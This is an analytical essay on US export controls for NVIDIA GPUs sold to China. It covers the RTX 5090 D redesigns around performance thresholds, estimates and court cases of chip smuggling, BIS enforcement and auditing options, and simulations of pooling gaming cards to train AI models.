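For the next generation, NVIDIA launched the Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, alongside the RTX 5090 in January 2025. This time it kept all the arithmetic units and all 32 GB of memory and reduced only the AI throughput, by 29%, so a gamer would lose very little.

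The H20 was a data-centre GPU for the Chinese market. Its TPP of about 2,370 was below the published list's threshold of 2,400 for a chip of its density, so it was legal under the published criteria. However, BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by informing it directly, and it does not normally publish such notices. A requirement of this kind ended the H20's sale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* quotes a company filing, according to which the government informed NVIDIA on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China.

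Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that the stated reason for the requirement was that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". BIS's rules on supercomputers are in part 744 of its regulations, and exporters can't use NAC for anything that needs a licence under that part. It seems very likely that the notice was based on part 744. If so, exporters could no longer have relied on a 25-day notification for the cards the notice covered.

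It is harder to establish whether the notice covered the 5090 D. Fortune (2025) describes the new controls as reaching the H20, AMD's MI308 "and their equivalents". The 5090 D seems a poor fit for "equivalents", since it is a gaming card with less than half the H20's memory bandwidth. But Wccftech's *GeForce RTX 5090D Is Reportedly Getting Banned In China In Q2* reported that board makers could no longer order the card's chip and that NVIDIA had suspended existing orders. It attributed this to a US limit of 1,400 GB per second on memory bandwidth, with a separate limit on the chip's other connections. The 5090 D's memory bandwidth was 1,792 GB per second.

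NVIDIA's next product makes the reported number credible. The 5090 D V2, launched in August 2025, has 24 GB of memory. Its memory bus, the set of wires between the chip and its memory, shrank from 512 to 384 bits, according to Telepolis.pl's *Chiny zatrzasnęły drzwi. Najbardziej ucierpi na tym NVIDIA*. At an unchanged memory speed, the new bandwidth is

$$1{,}792 \times \frac{384}{512} = 1{,}344 \text{ GB per second}$$

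which is 4% below 1,400. NVIDIA left the AI throughput where it was. It is difficult to see why the company would have given up a quarter of the memory and bandwidth of its most expensive gaming card in China unless it had been told of a limit close to that figure.

In the United States, the rules have begun to affect individual shoppers. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026) reports that a customer buying a prebuilt PC with an RTX 5090 had to sign a promise that the PC would not leave the country. The report is based on one Reddit post. If TechSpot describes the form accurately, Micro Center is stricter than BIS, whose ACA exception allows exports to most of the world.

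### China's refusal of the 5090 D V2

In May 2026 China itself reportedly blocked imports of the card. According to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*, customs added it to a list of banned goods on 15 May, during a state visit on which NVIDIA's chief executive accompanied President Trump. The newspaper cited a document and two people familiar with the matter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia humilié* summarises a similar industry account from the specialist site HKEPC, which reported that customs had told board makers it would not clear the card for import.

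Beijing gave no official reason. Industrial policy is a more likely motive than the one some people in the trade guessed, which is that the government disliked seeing a deliberately weakened product on sale. China wants its AI companies to buy domestic chips, and Tom's Hardware notes that it has also declined to let them buy the H200, a much stronger product that Washington has approved. AI developers were buying the V2 too, which undermined that policy. Telepolis describes workshops that move the chip to a new circuit board with modified firmware and give it 48 GB of memory.

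*Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a denial of the ban by Colorful, a board maker that was launching a new version of the card in June. Colorful had an interest in telling customers that its product was legal, while the Financial Times had a document. Still, the launch shows that at least one company expected to have chips to sell. Both accounts could be partly true if customs blocked new imports but left cards already in China alone.

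The French edition of Tom's Hardware adds that the V2 cannot legally be sold anywhere else. That looks wrong about US export law, since a gaming card scoring 4,750 is below the control threshold. NVIDIA made the V2 only for China, and the difficulty of selling a flagship with less memory elsewhere is a commercial problem. The import ban removed a card that US rules had twice forced NVIDIA to redesign but had never kept out of China, leaving the RTX 5080 as the strongest gaming card on the official market there.

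### What counts as a data-centre chip

Much of this depends on the phrase "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". BIS needs some such test because modern gaming chips have such high performance density. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5070, the midrange card at the top of Steam's hardware survey, at 988 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Halving that figure and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 1,976. The chip measures 263 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 7.5. A data-centre product with a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 5.92 falls into the most tightly controlled category, alongside NVIDIA's best server GPUs. The RTX 5070 exceeds both thresholds and stays out of that category only because it is not designed or marketed for data centres.

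Neither half of the phrase describes a physical property of the chip. NVIDIA uses the same chip in the RTX 4090 and the L40S, a server card, so the question of what engineers designed it for has no clear answer. A fan and a display socket are better evidence of the finished card's purpose, but a workshop can replace the fan, and the card can run in a server with the socket unused.

How a card is marketed is even harder to determine, because the entry doesn't define "marketed" or specify whose marketing counts. NVIDIA promotes the RTX 5090 for running AI models, though on a personal computer. The French Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese retailer JD.com had briefly listed the 5090 D V2 on a page of GPUs for AI. JD.com took the page down after the press noticed. If a shop's web page counts as marketing, any reseller could change a card's legal category. If only the manufacturer's brochures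 count, the manufacturer can choose the category by editing them. In a NAC notification, the exporter supplies the data sheet that shows how the card is marketed, and has an interest in the card being classed as a gaming product.

The classification does not depend on how the buyer uses the card. If someone installs a thousand 4090 Ds in a server hall, they still do not count as data-centre chips under entry 3A090, although separate end-use rules may apply. NVIDIA's driver licence bans data-centre use, which lends some support to the company's description of the cards.

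BIS is stricter with factories that make chips for other firms. Since 2025 such a factory must presume that an advanced chip it exports is a controlled data-centre product. It can overcome the presumption with an attestation from a chip designer that BIS accepts, or by showing that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (The limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.) A customer's word about the chip's purpose isn't enough. This works because there are few advanced factories and BIS can vet the main designers, but there is no comparable way to vet buyers of graphics cards.

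### Designing to the number

BIS could drop the marketing test and rely on measurements alone, but if it applied the data-centre thresholds to every chip, exporters would need a licence or an exception to ship the RTX 5070. If it instead applied the looser threshold of 4,800, it would stop controlling dense data-centre chips that score just below that number.

A purely technical test also gives the manufacturer a target. Customers pay for performance, so the most profitable legal card is usually the fastest one. When the limit is published, manufacturers predictably and lawfully design cards just below it. The 4090 D came in 2% under its limit and the 5090 D 1% under. The 5090 D V2 is 4% under the reported bandwidth limit, and the H20 was about 1% under the data-centre threshold that applied to it.

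NVIDIA also got better at choosing what to cut. For the 4090 D, it removed arithmetic units that games also use. For the 5090 D, it limited only the operations that TPP measures and left the memory alone, which TPP does not count. After regulators limited memory bandwidth, NVIDIA reduced it in the 5090 D V2. Regulators who limit one property at a time can expect the next product to be strong in all the others.

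The ignored property can matter more than the measured one. To generate text for a single user, a model must read practically all its weights from memory for each token (a word or part of a word). As a rough upper limit,

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{size of the model}}$$

A 20 GB model could produce at most about 90 tokens per second on either the RTX 5090 or the 5090 D. The 29% cut in AI throughput, made to comply with the published rule, therefore makes no difference to somebody who mainly wants to chat with a model. The later cut in bandwidth lowers the limit by a quarter, to 67 tokens per second on the V2.

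Keeping the thresholds secret would do little to stop NVIDIA from designing around them, because the company has to know the limit in order to obey it. BIS came close to secrecy with its April 2025 notice, and NVIDIA soon had a card under the limit. The secrecy mainly hurt outsiders, who had to infer the rule from news reports and the width of a memory bus.

### Why the thresholds may still have worked

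A defender of the rules can reply that gaming cards were never the main target. The chips that matter most for training large models score far above the threshold. NVIDIA's Rubin, at 35 petaflops on 4-bit numbers, scores about 140,000, or 29 times the threshold. NVIDIA could not make such a chip exempt by trimming its performance a few per cent; it would have to turn the chip into a much worse product.

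The threshold has also become stricter relative to current technology, even though BIS has not changed it. When BIS chose 4,800, NVIDIA's A100, then the standard data-centre GPU, scored only slightly more, at 4,992. The best gaming card that NVIDIA could sell in China without a licence scored 4,707 at the end of 2023 and 4,750 a generation later, a gain of 1%, while the full version improved by 27%. Data-centre GPUs improved almost ninefold from the H100 and H200, which score the same, to Rubin. At 16 bits the increase is about fourfold, because part of the gain comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic. If BIS leaves the threshold unchanged, chips redesigned to score just below it will fall further behind with each generation.

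Even a modest cut in AI performance raises costs for anyone who needs computing power in bulk. Matching the peak AI throughput of 1,000 RTX 5090s takes about 1,410 RTX 5090 Ds. At 575 watts each, the 410 extra cards draw up to 236 kilowatts. They also need more servers and cooling, and they increase traffic over the slow connections between cards. The buyer pays for the extra electricity every month, on top of the purchase price.

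The argument is strong for large training runs and weak for small ones. A laboratory that wanted eight RTX 4090s could get similar computing power from nine 4090 Ds, which is a minor inconvenience. Even with the larger cut in the next generation, it would need only twelve cards instead of eight. Somebody running a single copy of a model on one card may not notice the difference. The reduction in memory capacity is at least partly reversible, as the 48 GB conversions show, though the added memory can't be read any faster if the bus stays at 384 bits.

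Washington is now willing to consider selling China the H200, which has more than twice the RTX 5090's TPP score and over four times its memory. If that is acceptable, the RTX 5090's speed can't be the whole reason for keeping it out. A better reason is that an H200 licence names a buyer whom officials can investigate, while a gaming card sold over the counter in Singapore or Los Angeles may go to anyone. A TPP score doesn't identify the buyer, and RTX 5090s still turn up on sale in China.

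## What smuggling cases and estimates show about enforcement

Nobody seems to have published a count of the RTX 5090s that reach China. Researchers have instead tried to count restricted data-centre GPUs, which have fewer buyers and leave more paperwork. The most detailed attempt, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the top of the range would be most of it.

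### How Epoch AI reached its estimate

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways, once from chips leaving legal trade and once from chips on sale inside China.

For the export side, its researchers listed the diversions that indictments and press investigations alleged for 2024 and 2025. They then corrected the total for allegations that may be false and for smuggling that nobody noticed:

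$$\text{smuggled} \approx \frac{\text{alleged} \times \text{share that is true and arrived}}{\text{share detected}}$$

Epoch AI ran this as a simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value for each uncertain input to get a range of totals. A simpler calculation with single values shows that the total depends most on the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists detected. The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the chips in the largest case reached China, and between none and all of those in the second largest. Taking the middle of both ranges leaves about 191,000, and a 20% allowance for inaccurate reporting reduces that to 153,000. If authorities and journalists detected a quarter of all smuggling, the median assumption, the true total is about 610,000. If they detected 80%, it is 190,000, and if they detected 10%,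 it is 1.5 million.

The full simulation gave a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so varying the detection rate alone can produce nearly the whole range. But nobody has measured that rate. Epoch AI based its guess partly on the detection rates it gives for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It also argues that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals, which seems right. Its upper limit for the rate is 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote.

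The researchers calculated the Chinese-side estimate by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. They assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months when the US government blocked the H20. They also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and scaled the result up to include the rest. This gave a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

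Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulated totals, giving more weight to the export side. The combined range starts at 290,000, higher than the bottom of either original range, because two low draws rarely coincide. The narrower range is justified if the two methods' errors are independent. But both methods rely on some of the same cases and news reports, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

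Other estimates are close, but they are not fully independent of one another. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the think tank CNAS, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 for that year, but it took much of its seller model from that paper. The newsletter ChinaTalk also used the paper's 2024 figure as the starting point for its 2025 estimate.

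Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which they say imply a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Assuming 1,200 GPUs for each of the 57 server listings and 400 for each of the 75 card listings gives about the same total. Those figures are averages for sellers who stated how many they had, and many did not. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and expect that some listings were fake.

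### How far the documented cases go

The 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents are 43% of Epoch AI's median estimate and almost equal to the bottom of its range. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of them, and the figures for both are uncertain.

The larger case, at 141,000, concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of them in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors allege that most of these servers ended up in China, but they give a figure only for a few weeks of spring 2025, when at least $510 million worth went there. That is about a fifth of the total purchases, and the full amount sent to China is likely higher. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty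 in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported in October that one defendant, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, had pleaded guilty to four counts. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

The other large case, at 111,000, is based on the gap between the number of NVIDIA GPUs that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported and the number NVIDIA found at its sites. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 and that NVIDIA had found about 86,000. The remaining 50,000 may be in China, in storage or somewhere else. The Justice Department is now leading an investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, and Megaspeed has said that it follows the law. Without these two cases, the documented total would be about 30,000.

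Smaller prosecutions can provide more exact figures. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling. The conspirators exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of GPUs, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in NVIDIA products and cash. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that, according to the plea agreement, are believed to have reached China. Smugglers can evidently try to export many more chips than actually arrive.

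A case from October 2026 supports the assumption that much smuggling had gone undetected. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling more than $300 million in servers. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* dates the alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024, but the case was not on Epoch AI's list in April 2026. One order in the indictment was for 27 H100 servers, for $7.6 million in total. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about $35,000 per GPU, so $300 million would buy about 8,500 GPUs. If prosecutors prove the case, it will add roughly 3% to the documented total.

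Chinese records confirm that restricted chips reach China, but they are a poor guide to how many do. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. It also identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 alone is 280,000 chips, 5,000 times the number in the universities' contracts. C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly and considers its totals almost certainly too low, so they can't be used to tell whether the true number is 100,000 or a million. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and concluded that export controls had caused shortages without cutting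 off the military's access.

### Six officers and some trackers

Grunewald and Fist report that BIS had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024. The Super Micro case alone involves servers worth 45 times that amount. The agency had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly two Mandarin speakers on staff. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also restrict what its officers can investigate inside China.

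BIS is growing. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that Congress has approved an additional $44 million for work against illegal technology exports. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions in fiscal 2027, compared with a total BIS budget of $191 million when Grunewald and Fist wrote. BIS also announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for illegal transfers of chip technology to China. But about $347 million of that came from two companies, Applied Materials and Cadence, which sold chip-making equipment and design technology. The penalties therefore show little about how well BIS polices GPUs, let alone gaming cards.

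US authorities have also put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips, according to a Reuters report citing two people with direct knowledge (The Nation [Thailand], *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers (Crouse, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, 2025). Dell said it was not aware of any such programme, and NVIDIA declined to comment (The Citizen, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*). American investigators have used such trackers for decades, although their use in semiconductor shipments is relatively new (Fortune, *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, 2025).

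A tracker is a form of telemetry, but it is much less intrusive than a reporting function inside every chip because investigators attach it to one shipment they already suspect. For the same reason, trackers don't help much with gaming cards. Each server in the $7.6 million order cost about $280,000, as much as 56 RTX 5090s at the September shop price. Investigators can follow a few crates of servers, but they would first need a reason to suspect a particular box of gaming cards.

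### Pallets, a web shop and one court case

The best evidence that people smuggle restricted gaming cards comes from a prosecution mainly about data-centre GPUs. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* accuses two people in California of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. According to the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*, US customs officers checked a December 2024 shipment from the pair's company, ALX Solutions, that contained both H100s and RTX 4090s.

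Even in this case, the numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI lists about 1,600 H100s and no gaming cards. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that ALX had bought over 200 H100 chips from Super Micro. Epoch AI's researchers may have taken the 200 to be servers with eight chips each, which would give 1,600, or they may have known of other purchases.

The evidence for the RTX 5090 is weaker still. In autumn 2025 a Reddit user posted pictures that appeared to show pallets of the board maker MSI's RTX 5090s in China. The pictures don't establish when or where they were taken, or how many cards were in the boxes. PC Gamer reported that MSI said it had "never officially sold or distributed" the card in China. MSI added that its serial-number tracking showed such cards came mainly from overseas retail markets, through unauthorised distributors or resellers.

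MSI's statement is more useful than the pictures. The company did not dismiss the cards as fakes, and its reference to serial numbers suggests that it had traced at least some of them. But MSI had an interest in placing the leak outside its own supply chain, and it gave no figures to support that claim. If the claim is right, shops or their customers supplied most of the cards, and checks on MSI's direct customers would have missed them.

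In May 2026 the RTX 5090 appeared on JD.com for 35,999 yuan, or roughly $5,000. TweakTown's *Popular Chinese retailer JD briefly listed banned RTX 5090* relays posts on X saying that the seller was a third party using JD's platform, although the storefront's name suggested JD itself. The listing disappeared after people began discussing it. It doesn't show that the seller had any cards in stock or that anyone bought one.

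Plans and tenders show demand rather than deliveries. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) includes a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for ten RTX 4090s, for a project to control a container terminal remotely. The university had not yet awarded the contract. A news report reposted by LexisNexis describes a much larger plan for a computing hub in Xinjiang with 12,000 RTX 4090s and more than 8,000 H200s. Nobody has shown that the project's owners bought the chips.

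Restricted gaming cards reach China in unknown numbers. Few smuggling cases involve them, which may mean that few people smuggle them in bulk, or that investigators with limited staff prefer cases where one server is worth dozens of cards. These explanations are hard to tell apart. Large server orders go through a few manufacturers and buyers, who exchange contracts, end-user statements and emails that prosecutors can later obtain, while a shop that sells an RTX 5090 may have only a receipt.

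### What a random check would find

Suppose that smugglers divert 10,000 gaming cards in a year, slightly fewer than the Xinjiang plan called for. Manufacturers shipped about 47.8 million add-in boards in the year to June 2026, so one card in 4,780 is diverted. If inspectors check 1,000 cards at random, the probability that they find at least one diverted card is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{10{,}000}{47{,}800{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 19\%$$

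Inspectors would need to check about 14,300 cards to have a 95% chance of finding at least one diverted card. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that inspectors can sample from all the cards, including those already in China, and can recognise a diverted card when they see it. Almost everyone they visited would be an ordinary gamer, and a check that found one diverted card would still leave the other 9,999 to find.

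Detection is less likely if a single buyer holds all 10,000 cards and every other owner has one. Inspectors who visit 1,000 randomly chosen owners then have about a one in 48,000 chance of visiting that buyer.

By contrast, a server maker might have 300 foreign customers for restricted GPUs (an illustrative number), one of whom diverts them. Inspecting 100 customers at random would give a one in three chance of reaching the diverter, and a few teams of inspectors could visit all 300 in a year. They could start with the largest orders, because server makers know who placed them. One successful visit could expose thousands of missing GPUs.

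Inspections can fail. The Super Micro indictment alleges that the defendants set out to deceive the company's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors. A $120 million order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by NVIDIA, yet the GPUs reportedly still went to China. If inspectors overlook half of all diversions, visiting all 300 customers gives a 50% chance of catching the one who diverts. That is still far better than the odds for gaming cards, and it doesn't require entering anyone's home.

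### Measures that need no telemetry

Checks on bulk buyers offer the same advantage for gaming cards as inspections do for servers. At the September price, 10,000 RTX 5090s would cost about $50 million. A distributor would notice an order of that size and could ask who the buyer is and where the cards will go. Shops could do the same for anyone who buys more than, say, 20 in a month. Computer builders and university laboratories would have to answer some questions, but a gamer buying one card would not. The checks would miss a stockpile built from many small purchases from unconnected sellers, which is roughly how MSI's account would explain the pallets.

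Distributor audits can pick up some of that pattern and trace a stockpile back to the distributor or shop that supplied it. Auditors can look for distributors whose cards keep turning up in China, as shown by serial numbers, or whose orders far exceed what their region normally buys. Grunewald and Fist report that some chip companies already audit distributors' sales data and verify customers' addresses, but they doubt that such steps would reduce smuggling dramatically, because most of it probably happens after the distributor has sold the chips.

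BIS can also make due diligence a condition of an export licence. American law now gives exporters a reason not to check too closely because, according to Grunewald and Fist, exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. Under a licence condition, failing to check would itself be a breach. BIS already attaches conditions to H200 sales to China, including limits tied to sales to American customers, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

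Some evidence suggests that checks by sellers work. Gerut describes an alleged attempt to buy 750 servers for $170 million, which one company's compliance controls stopped. A later attempt by the same group to buy another 500 also failed. A large order of gaming cards could face similar checks, but only if the exporter needs a licence or voluntarily accepts a duty to check buyers. Most exports of gaming cards don't need a licence. BIS could extend the duty to distributors abroad more easily than to every shop they supply.

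Refusing warranty and support makes diverted hardware less useful without revealing where it is. NVIDIA told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. That could hurt the owner of a large server cluster, which needs regular maintenance and software fixes. Gaming cards are simpler, and someone with 10,000 of them can replace the few that break with spares. MSI also refuses warranty cover for RTX 5090s in China, which hurts people who bought one second-hand without knowing its history.

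The refusal may even deprive MSI of information, because owners who know MSI will reject their claims have no reason to file them. An owner who files a warranty claim voluntarily gives the company a serial number and an address, and a hundred claims from one address would be a strong clue that the cards are in a server hall.

Whistleblower rewards are probably the best of these measures for finding a stockpile built up through small purchases. Ten thousand cards need a building, a lot of electricity and people to install them, so several employees and suppliers will know about them. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act on 20 May 2026, and the House received it the next day, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says that informants would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, and that BIS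 would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. For a penalty like the $252 million that BIS imposed on Applied Materials, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million.

National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* describes some American programmes that already pay informants in export cases, but the bill would create one specifically for BIS. The new programme would work best against companies that the United States can fine. An employee in a Chinese data centre would take a serious personal risk by informing, and might receive nothing if BIS could not collect a fine from the employer. Large numbers of tips about single cards on auction sites would also use up investigators' time.

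None of this helps with one card sold to one shopper. The purchase is too small for a bulk check, and an auditor checking the shop's books sees an ordinary sale. No licence officer reviews a domestic purchase, the buyer may never need a repair, and the only person who could report it may be the buyer. There may also be no offence at the time of sale, because someone can buy a card to play games and sell it a year later to a stranger who takes it abroad.

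## Simulations of what pooled consumer cards could do

Licences, audits and tips can all miss a card that one person buys over the counter. How much this matters depends on whether people have one such card or a hundred thousand, and on whether they want to train a model or only run one, since training takes far more computing power.

### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

Building a large language model starts with pre-training, in which computers adjust all the model's weights over an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on much less text, for example to make the model follow instructions. Running the model leaves its weights unchanged. A common approximation for the arithmetic in both kinds of training is

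$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the text. Each token costs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out the corrections. Running a model requires only the first two.

Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, is a convenient example because *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives token counts for both pre-training (about 1.1 trillion) and fine-tuning (14.8 billion). The table shows how long one RTX 5090 would need for each task. The training rows ignore memory limits and assume that the card sustains 30% of its peak 16-bit speed, the share that *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) assumes for a large data centre.

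| Task | Operations | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.8 × 10²³ | 240 years |
| Fine-tuning | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 3.2 years |
| Writing a 1,000-token answer | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | about 20 seconds |

Training also takes far more memory than running the finished model. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 36 GB, so two cards could run it. Training commonly needs around 16 bytes per weight, or 1,150 GB, which is the memory of 36 cards. With methods that train only a small set of added weights, one card can fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens in less than a day. A single owner can therefore run and fine-tune modest models, but pre-training a large one requires pooling many cards.

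### The IAPS simulation

Erich Grunewald, who later co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, tried to work out in May 2024 how far pooling could go. His report for IAPS simulates Chinese buyers who acquire as many top gaming cards as they can up to 2035. The three scenarios differ in how much the buyers invest and how much of the consumer market they can reach:

- **Baseline.** The buyers import cards legally and hold back enough to avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS considers this likely if China's chip making stays constrained and export policy on gaming cards changes little.
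- **Massive investment.** They spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS finds this implausible, because BIS would react, and treats it as an upper bound.
- **Improved enforcement.** They have less access to legal cards and must buy some from smugglers.

IAPS concluded that a well-resourced effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards in ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by a factor of about three. IAPS recommends licence decisions, due diligence and a bigger budget for BIS, none of which requires telemetry from the cards.

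To estimate how well consumer cards would train large models, Grunewald reviewed the technical literature and interviewed experts in distributed computing. He found practical obstacles, including driver software and the shape of the cards, which a substantial engineering effort could probably overcome. Even then, data-centre GPUs would be about three times as fast in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035, but the cards' lower price would more than make up for this. If a card costs a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU, a dollar spent on cards buys 3.3 times as much training at a third of the speed, and twice as much at a fifth of the speed.

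The resulting stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with the compute IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It would not be enough to keep up with the frontier. It would probably have at most a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips, so IAPS thought the decision to stockpile would depend mostly on how good and plentiful those chips became.

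### How the forecast looks in late 2026

The claim about GPT-4 is plausible in theory. Epoch AI estimates that training a model of that generation took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. On the assumptions used for the table, just under 40,000 RTX 5090s could perform that many operations in 100 days. More would be needed in practice, because gaming cards lose time exchanging data over slow connections, but IAPS's stockpile was many times larger.

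IAPS was also right that the stockpile could not keep up with frontier training. Epoch AI puts the largest training runs of late 2025 at up to about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which 1.1 million RTX 5090s would take 100 days to perform. Frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a stockpile that was just big enough at the end of 2025 would be about five times too small a year later.

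IAPS probably underestimated how far gaming cards trail data-center chips in speed. Its threefold gap for 2025 roughly fits an RTX 5090 against the H100, which dates from 2022. But by 2025 NVIDIA was selling the B200, with about six times the 5090's peak 8-bit throughput, and Rubin is further ahead. Peak figures aren't training speeds, so this is only a rough check, but it is hard to see how the real gap could be as small as IAPS expected.

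IAPS also predicted that Chinese AI chips would perform about as well as top gaming cards. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* rates Huawei's Ascend 910B at a third of an H100's performance, which the RTX 4090 also reaches in 8-bit arithmetic. The newer Ascend 910C reaches a third of a B200's performance, or roughly that of two RTX 5090s. A Chinese laboratory that can buy either Ascend chip has less reason to build a large cluster of gaming cards.

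CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* stresses that chip quality alone is not enough, because leading models also need very large numbers of chips. Epoch AI's smuggling report can be used to calculate a rough ceiling on Chinese output. It estimates that documented smuggling, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equals about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025. That implies legal imports and domestic production totaled 1.1 to 1.2 million, of which about 220,000 were H20s. Chinese factories can therefore have supplied at most about 950,000, and less if other legal imports were large. A fifth of that is 190,000 H100-equivalents, or about 450,000 RTX 5090s. Output has probably grown in 2026, since Huawei has bought over $9 billion worth of tools for its own factories, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

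National shares may be the wrong measure. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match American training runs. It gives xAI's Memphis cluster of about 100,000 GPUs as the scale of a leading run. If those are H100s, about 240,000 RTX 5090s would have the same peak 8-bit throughput, a number well within the range IAPS simulated. But the cards' weak connections would matter more in such a cluster, because the chips would have to work together on one model.

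No gaming-card stockpile of this size has come to light. The 12,000 RTX 4090s in the unconfirmed Xinjiang plan would supply only about 4,000 H100-equivalents. IAPS warned that smuggled data-centre GPUs could make gaming cards unnecessary, and that seems to have happened. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled. Matching their arithmetic throughput with gaming cards would take 1.6 million RTX 5090s, and so far more devices.

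### A year's top gaming cards in H100-equivalents

Export enforcement would have to worry most about RTX 5090s, so it helps to know how much computing power a year's supply of them represents. The conversion is

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = B \times s \times \frac{p_{5090}}{p_{\text{H100}}}$$

where B is the number of add-in boards shipped in a year, s is the share that are RTX 5090s, and the p's are the throughputs of the two chips. B is about 47 million. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by dense 8-bit operations. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion of these per second and the RTX 5090 about 838 trillion, half its 4-bit rate, so one card counts as 0.42 of an H100. Much training uses 16-bit numbers, at which the card is worth only 0.21.

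The least certain input is s, the RTX 5090's share of new sales, which neither JPR nor NVIDIA publishes. The cheaper RTX 5080 is in fewer than 2% of the computers in Steam's survey, but a current model's share of new sales should be higher than its share of all cards in use. A reasonable guess for the RTX 5090 is therefore 2%, with 1% and 4% as alternatives.

| RTX 5090s as a share of boards | Cards per year | H100-equivalents (8-bit) | H100-equivalents (16-bit) |
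|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 470,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 2% | 940,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 4% | 1,880,000 | 800,000 | 400,000 |

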